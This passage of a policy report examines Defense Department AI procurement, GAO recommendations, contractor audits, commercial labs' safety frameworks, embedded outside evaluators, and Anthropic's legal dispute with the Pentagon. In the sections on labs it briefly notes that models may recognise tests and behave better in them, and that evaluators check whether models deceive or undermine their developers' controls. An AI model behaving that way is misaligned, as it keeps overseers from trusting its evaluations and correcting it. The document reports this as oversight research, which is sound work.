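A civilian case is even closer to that of the vehicle detector. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought software that assessed damage to buildings from aerial images. Officials noticed that the model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record of what they said. FEMA kept using the vendor for another 12 months, so staff in other regions could have relied on the results without knowing about the weakness. It has since retired the system. The Army could just as easily lose what it knows about the vehicle detector's performance in forest if the one official who watched the trials changes jobs.

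FEMA also used an existing contract to buy a tool that drafts plans for reducing disaster damage, because a new contract would have taken too long. The existing contract limited the terms officials could add, and they couldn't require the vendor to run tests after the award. Program offices that follow the January strategy's deadlines may face the same choice.

Some of the missing lessons concern money. Proposals for targeting software on the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle included licence fees of about $300,000 per vehicle per year. The Army rejected the fees, which would have totalled more than $500 million a year. Knowing this would help another program office with a similar quote, particularly if the fee would use up its testing budget.

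GAO recommended that the Department require officials to collect such lessons, including good contract clauses, and share them with other agencies. The Department agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

### Slow progress on older recommendations

In 2022 GAO asked the Department to define who does what when its organisations work together on AI. CDAO's charter did not appear until November 2024, and it needed updating after the reorganisation of August 2025. Officials told GAO in August 2026 that they expected to finish the update and a companion directive on the components' roles by April 2027.

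In 2023 GAO recommended that the Department issue Department-wide guidance on buying AI, and that each military department then issue its own. By May 2025 the Department had partly carried out its part of the recommendations. At last report, the Army, Navy and Air Force were waiting for it to finish, although several Navy commands had started drafting their own policies. Recommendations on identifying the Department's AI workforce are also open, and GAO gives March 2027 as the estimated completion date for one of them.

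A closed recommendation isn't always evidence of better engineering. GAO had also asked for a plan to bring users onto the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI. The Department instead ended support for the platform and offered alternatives, and GAO marked the recommendation as implemented. That was fair, since the alternatives met the same need, but it doesn't show whether any product became more reliable.

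### Why there is no public audit of a contractor

No public audit of a contractor's Responsible AI practice appears to exist as of early December 2026. GAO and the Inspector General mainly examine government bodies, so what their reports say about companies comes from officials. The Defense Contract Audit Agency audits companies, but it focuses on costs and accounting and rarely publishes its reports. The government's ratings of contractors' past performance aren't public either.

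Much of the work is classified. GAO chose the four Department purchases in its April study from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities, and its public 2022 report omits information the Department considered sensitive. Secrecy can also hinder the engineering. A Marine Corps respondent to the 2025 survey complained that Responsible AI tools weren't available in the classified environment, so a contractor on a classified project may have to work through the Toolkit's questions on paper.

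Companies also protect their data and methods as trade secrets, sometimes even from their customers. The Air Force complained about this with models it had bought. An official who learns a trade secret at work can commit a crime by disclosing it without authorization.

Finally, most federal agencies must publish an inventory of their uses of AI, but the Department of Defense is exempt. Some of its newest AI deals are "other transaction" agreements, which GAO has found carry a risk of less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts.

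As a result, a contractor with excellent records looks much the same from outside as one with none. The audits are evidence that some customers asked for too little, but they can't show how many companies did more than their customers asked. To make this easier to judge, a program office could have an independent reviewer publish an unclassified summary of each project. It could state how many releases the company tested and how many it held back, without revealing what the detector can find.

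### What an assessor should ask for

GAO's accountability framework for AI is a good starting point, because it follows a system from design through to monitoring. Martin (2021), in *GAO Develops Framework to Guide AI Accountability*, reports that experts from government, industry and nonprofit organisations contributed to it. The framework groups its practices under governance, data, performance and monitoring. An assessor still has to turn these into records that a company can hand over. For the vehicle detector, the list might look like this:

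| Ask for | What to check | What a gap may mean |
|---|---|---|
| The signed contract and a list of its AI duties | Each duty has a location and a way to check it | Nobody can enforce the principles, and the program office may be at fault |
| The worksheet of concerns | Forest, civilian trucks and hasty operators each have an owner and a requirement number | The team didn't look for risks, or accepted them without telling anyone |
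| The traceability matrix | Each requirement has a test and a result | The company promised something it never tested |
| The data card and labelling instructions | Images per terrain, and a measured rate of label errors | The company doesn't know its data's weak spots, or a supplier holds the records |
| The release list and model card | The tested version is the one in service | The test results belong to different software |
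| The result of every trial, including misses | Place, date, flight and vehicle for each | The percentage may count video frames as trials or leave out failures |
| The operator test | Army operators, a realistic workload and deliberately wrong marks | The human check is only an assumption |
| Tests of the stop command | A full queue, a frozen program and a lost radio link | Operators may be unable to stop the software when it misbehaves |
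| The monitoring plan and the latest monthly check | A named reviewer, a budget and an alarm threshold | Performance may have fallen without anyone noticing |
| The incident log | Cause, repair and retest for each incident | If the log is empty, people may not be reporting incidents |
| The subcontracts | Clauses that match the prime contractor's duties | The prime contractor can't keep its own promises |
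| Approvals of past releases | Names, dates and any release held back | The review may be a formality |

An assessor should find out why something is missing before blaming the company. The operator test may be missing because the Army never supplied operators. If the contract didn't require monitoring and the company didn't do any, the program office shares the responsibility. If the company says a record exists but is classified, an official with the right clearance can inspect it and confirm in writing what it covers.

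If the company traces all 20 marks the government picks under R3, the government can be 95 percent confident only that the company can trace at least 86 percent of all marks. That may be enough for a first inspection, but after an incident the assessor should ask the company to trace the mark that caused it.

Contradictory records are more worrying than a missing record, and an assessor is most likely to find them by following one requirement through every document. Suppose the model card records 29 detections out of 29 vehicles in forest at night, but the flight log for the same trials lists 33 vehicles. The other four may have been outside the camera's view, in which case the testers were right to exclude them. But if the detector missed them, its detection rate was 88 percent and it failed the test.

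## How commercial AI labs handle the same problems

An assessor who follows one requirement through the vehicle detector's records may reach a part that the contractor didn't build, such as a commercial lab's language model that writes a short report on each flight. The contractor can show its own tests of those reports, but the lab holds the evidence about the model's training, weaknesses and safeguards.

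Labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google designed their safety processes for a different kind of product. A contractor usually builds for a customer who can describe the job, so it mainly asks whether the product does that job. A lab trains a model before anyone knows most of the ways it will be used, then sells it to millions of people, so its safety staff mainly ask what harm the model could do.

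| Question | Contractor building the detector | Commercial lab |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The customer, in the contract | The lab, in a policy it can revise |
| What triggers safeguards? | The mission's risks, such as a strike on a farmer's truck | The model's measured abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon |
| What do they test? | Set tasks under stated conditions | Dangerous abilities, resistance to misuse, and signs that the model deceives people |
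| What do they publish? | Usually very little | Safety frameworks, test results and some outside reviews, with redactions |
| Who can stop a release? | The customer, and sometimes an office in the company | The lab's own leaders or board |
| Who checks from outside? | Government testers, who rarely publish | Evaluators whom the lab invites |

### Safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a lab's plan for managing severe risks from its most capable models. It describes dangerous abilities, the level at which each becomes a serious concern, and the safeguards the lab intends to have in place by the time a model reaches that level. California now requires large developers to publish one, but the law lets them decide most of the content.

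Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July, sets thresholds for four kinds of model:

- one that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons;
- one that replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind;
- one with enough access and capacity for deception that it could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results;
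- one that automates or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams.

Anthropic promises to keep its protections against known weapons at least as strong as they are now. These protections include filters for dangerous requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security for the model's weights. The policy also lists weapons development among the research fields that matter, but Anthropic's tests in this category currently cover only AI research.

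The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks model abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "high" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" needs them during development too. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" in much the same way. Each company judges for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient.

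A lab can also change its framework. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. The company can still pause whenever it thinks it should. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. GovAI's first reaction was "rather negative", though it noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing safeguard.

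Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. In the version history, Anthropic (2026) admits some lapses. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after the policy's three-month limit, then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work. The explanation is reasonable, and few contractors would publish such a lapse. But a contractor that missed a test date couldn't double the interval without its customer's agreement.

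Thresholds based on measured abilities are harder to apply than they look. Anthropic's research threshold can be met if AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. If the effective computing power behind a model normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold at the doubled rate.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's baseline isn't quite the same as the policy's, but the estimate is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has crossed the policy's threshold. The vehicle detector's testers have similar trouble when the true detection rate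 is close to 90 percent. Unlike METR, which can't rerun the past year, they can film more trucks to get a more precise estimate.

### System cards, risk reports and usage policies

A system card is a document that a lab publishes with a new model. It developed from the model card, but it also covers safeguards and can exceed a hundred pages. Labs sometimes admit awkward facts in these cards. In the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it liked.

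Labs have no common format for these cards. Mowshowitz finds in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's card for that model leaves out a lot that Anthropic's cards include. This is one commentator's view, but a contractor comparing two models would face the same difficulty. If a card omits a test, the lab may not have run it, or may have run it without publishing the result.

Anthropic now also publishes periodic risk reports, which assess the overall danger from its models. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* is structured much like the assurance cases that CDAO recommends to military programs. It makes numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has a severe hidden flaw. A program office would want a numerical probability instead, but nobody can run repeated independent trials of a catastrophe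 to measure one. The report also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and so behave better in them.

A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with a model, such as running fraud schemes. Labs enforce it by using filters, monitoring traffic and closing accounts. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002 percent broke its rules on elections (*Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, 2026). If that percentage refers to the whole sample, it is about five conversations, so the true rate could easily be half or double that. The analysis would also miss any violation the software didn't recognise.

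Anthropic could make this estimate because the conversations passed through its own service. When a model runs on a closed military network, the lab may not see any of the conversations. It then has to rely mainly on the contract's restrictions and the customer's honesty.

### Outside evaluators

Outside groups have tested labs' models for years, often under conditions that weaken the evidence. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR disclosed this at the top of its post. Readers still can't tell whether METR would have written something different without that review, even if the staff changed nothing.

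A pilot earlier in the year went better. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could assess the risk of AI agents working against the companies that use them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no company removed information important to its conclusions.

In October Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. The team's six members work with company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*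 (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) points out, but it can require redactions.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

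METR had the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, but they know where they are relying on it. By contrast, government testers may see every truck the vehicle detector misses, but the public may never learn that it was tested.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which introduced four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Two of the assessors also published accounts: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

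| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what employees say |
| Goodfire | Examines models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
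| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, such as a gap in the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

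Transluce's limit is stricter. If an unreleased model deceives its testers, Transluce can't publish the result. It will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people with authority over the company will know. Transluce can publish what access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That conclusion seems right for now, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange broader access in early 2027.

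### Anthropic's dispute with the Department

Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, drawing largely on the appeals court's opinion.

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to media reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding. Emil Michael, the Department's technology chief, wrote that it raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Later that month Hegseth ordered that AI contracts include "any lawful use" terms.

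| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and demands that the company accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Claude presents a significant supply chain risk in the Department's systems |
| 6 March | The Department's Chief Information Officer orders Anthropic's products removed within 180 days |
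| 19 March | The Department sends Anthropic its supporting materials |
| 3 June | Hegseth declines to reconsider |
| 27 August | A federal court in California sets aside a separate designation, made under another law |
| 25 September | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upholds the exclusion by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

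The two courts could reach different results because they applied different laws. The California case concerned a section of the military procurement code that defines supply chain risk narrowly. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with that ruling, but it applied a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function.

Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this requires no bad motive because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it has no back door or remote kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Department can't be expected to use old versions forever. It also found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its public support for AI regulation,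 which the First Amendment protects. The majority considered any failure to give advance notice harmless because Anthropic had since presented its case and lost.

Judge Henderson dissented. Because the same law mentions sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, Henderson read "manipulate" as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not openly stated restrictions. Henderson also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

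The majority's point about training could apply to almost any AI supplier. The maker of the vehicle detector, for example, also changes how its product behaves whenever it retrains the model. Anthropic's case seems to differ because the company had refused a term the Department considered essential, and officials doubted its future cooperation. A contractor can't easily tell from this how much disagreement is safe.

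In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that the Department skipped the notice Congress required. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon declined to comment. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The court appears not to have ruled on the petition by early December, so the exclusion remains in force.

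### The terms other labs accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department. OpenAI describes limits similar to Anthropic's, though The Intercept interprets them as permitting whatever the government considers legal.

The wording of the two companies' prohibitions would matter if government lawyers concluded that the Department may lawfully buy location data on millions of Americans and search it with a language model. Anthropic's prohibition would probably still forbid this as mass surveillance, but OpenAI's would not if The Intercept is right.

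Google and xAI, which signed similar prototype deals in July 2025, appear to have had no comparable public dispute with the Department, but that doesn't show exactly what they accepted. OpenAI had already removed a general ban on military uses from its usage policy in January 2024, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

### Who should decide what a model may do

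The government argues that elected bodies, rather than suppliers, should set limits on the military. It also argues that if each supplier added its own prohibitions, a commander would have to know which company's model was inside each tool before using it. The appeals court accepted that the Department could make a "clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every prime contractor.

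Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that Michael believes labs must be careful about the "weaponization potential" of the models they release. This is consistent with the Department's position that labs should restrict what criminals and foreign enemies can do with a model, but not what the US military can do.

A developer has two arguments for setting limits. The first is that it knows its model better than the customer does. It has seen the training data and the failed tests, and if it doubts that the model can reliably choose targets, the Department should want to know. The second is that companies may generally choose what to sell. The Department can buy from another company, but Anthropic argues that the Department shouldn't be able to punish a refusal. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk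 Ban* summarises this part of Anthropic's petition.

The argument from knowledge is strong for autonomous weapons, because a language model's reliability there is doubtful and the developer has relevant evidence. But it mainly supports a duty to warn and a right not to vouch for the model, and it would no longer hold if tests showed that the model worked. The argument is weak for mass surveillance, since a model may be very good at searching millions of messages. The developer's objection to that use is about rights, and the government can fairly reply that elected bodies should decide such questions.

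The democratic argument explains why the Department may insist on its terms and take its business elsewhere, but it doesn't by itself justify making other contractors remove the product from systems they build for the Department. For that, the Department has to show a genuine risk to those systems, which is what the judges disagreed about.

Contracts can address part of this. The Department could keep the right to decide on every lawful use, while promising to test the model for each new high-risk use and show the developer the results. The developer could then point out a flawed test but could not block the use. Anthropic might not accept this arrangement for surveillance, because it would still object even if the model passed.

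### When a lab's model fails inside a contractor's product

The dispute reached Palantir because contractors and labs no longer work separately. Central Command used Claude through Palantir's software, and labs now hold their own contracts with the Department. A failure in a product that combines a lab's model with a contractor's software can involve four or five organisations, each with part of the evidence.

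In the flight report example, the contractor that makes the detector buys a lab's model through a reseller and installs it on an Army server. It tests the model's reports on 299 flight logs and finds no invented vehicles. Six months later the lab releases a newer version, and the program office wants it within 30 days. The contractor checks 20 reports from the new version, sees nothing wrong and installs it.

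The next week a report describes five army trucks travelling together. The log shows that the operator had confirmed two of the marks and rejected the other three as farm trucks. An intelligence officer relies on the report, and a patrol stops three farmers.

The contractor reruns both versions on the original 299 logs. The older version again adds nothing, while the newer version adds vehicles to 12 reports, or 4 percent. At that rate, a check of 20 reports would find no errors about 44 percent of the time. In all 12 reports, the extra vehicles come from marks that an operator had rejected. The contractor's software passes these marks to the model with the letter R beside them, and the newer version sometimes treats R as "reported".

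| Organisation | Evidence it holds | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Army unit | The video, the operator's decisions and the report the officer read | Switch off the reports and use the list of marks |
| Contractor | The instructions and data it gives the model, and its tests of both versions | Change the input, add a check, or restore the older version with approval |
| Reseller | The licence and any notices from the lab | Pass on questions and warnings |
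| Lab | Training data, its own tests and complaints from other customers | Retrain the model or warn customers |
| Program office | The contract, the request for the newer version and the approval | Require a new test, approve the repair or accept the risk |

The Department's October guidance on language models recognises part of this problem. According to Harper, it says that how much a contractor can disclose depends on its place in the supply chain, and that more information is generally available closer to the developer. In this case the lab also has no record of the failed report, because the model runs on an Army server, and the contractor can't send the lab a classified log. The contractor should instead build and send an unclassified log that produces the same error.

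The contractor's quickest repair is to leave rejected marks out of the input. It should also add a few lines of ordinary code that compare each report with the confirmed marks and hold back any report that doesn't match. It then needs 299 new logs for a retest. The lab could take months to retrain the model, and retraining might introduce a different error.

The Army would normally claim against the prime contractor, which signed the contract. Whether the contractor can recover anything from the reseller or the lab depends on the licence, and commercial licences rarely guarantee accuracy for a particular use. The contractor also deserves most of the blame for the engineering failure, since it used an unexplained abbreviation and replaced the model after only a cursory test. The program office shares the blame if its deadline left no time for proper testing. The lab would share it too if it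 knew that the newer version handled such abbreviations differently and told nobody. Under the "responsible" principle, the officer is still responsible for sending the patrol.

The contractor's agreement with the lab or reseller should provide a fixed model version, notice of changes, and a named contact for failures. The contractor should also keep a second lab's model tested and ready. After the order of 6 March, a contractor using Claude in the Department's systems had at most 180 days to replace it, a deadline that is much easier to meet for a company that already has a test set and an alternative model.

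### What each group could borrow

Contractors could give independent reviewers the same right that the labs' evaluators have to describe what they can't publish. A reviewer of the vehicle detector might write, "I saw the results for all six conditions. My conclusion that the detector meets its requirement depends on figures the Army removed." Congress and the public would learn from this that somebody independent has checked, while an enemy would learn almost nothing. The reviewer would also need the right to publish a conclusion that the detector fails its requirement, which the Department may be reluctant to grant.

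A contractor could also copy the labs' practice of paying outsiders who find ways past their filters. It could pay a bonus to any security-cleared tester who finds a new way to hide a truck from the detector.

Labs could learn more from the contractors' habit of agreeing on a test before running it. Before testing a model, a lab could publish the pass mark, the number of trials and the name of the person who can stop a release, and let outsiders keep the test questions. This would make it harder to explain away a bad result or move a threshold after the test. Labs could also list the tasks for which they have evidence of a model's performance, so a contractor would know, for example, whether anyone had tried it on military flight logs.

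Some practices wouldn't transfer between contractors and labs. The labs' capability thresholds are of no use for the vehicle detector, because they concern dangerous abilities such as designing a virus, not errors such as mistaking a farm truck for a tank. Publishing the detector's detection rates by terrain, as a system card would, could show an enemy where to hide. Labs, in turn, can't test a general-purpose model under every condition of use, because customers keep inventing new ones.

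Control after delivery is the hardest practice to transfer to defense work. A lab can monitor its public service for misuse, change the filters overnight and close accounts. NSPM-11 treats a supplier's power to do such things to a system that troops depend on as a risk to remove. A lab that sells to the Department therefore has to find more of the system's faults before delivery, as the detector's maker does, because it may need the government's approval to correct them later.
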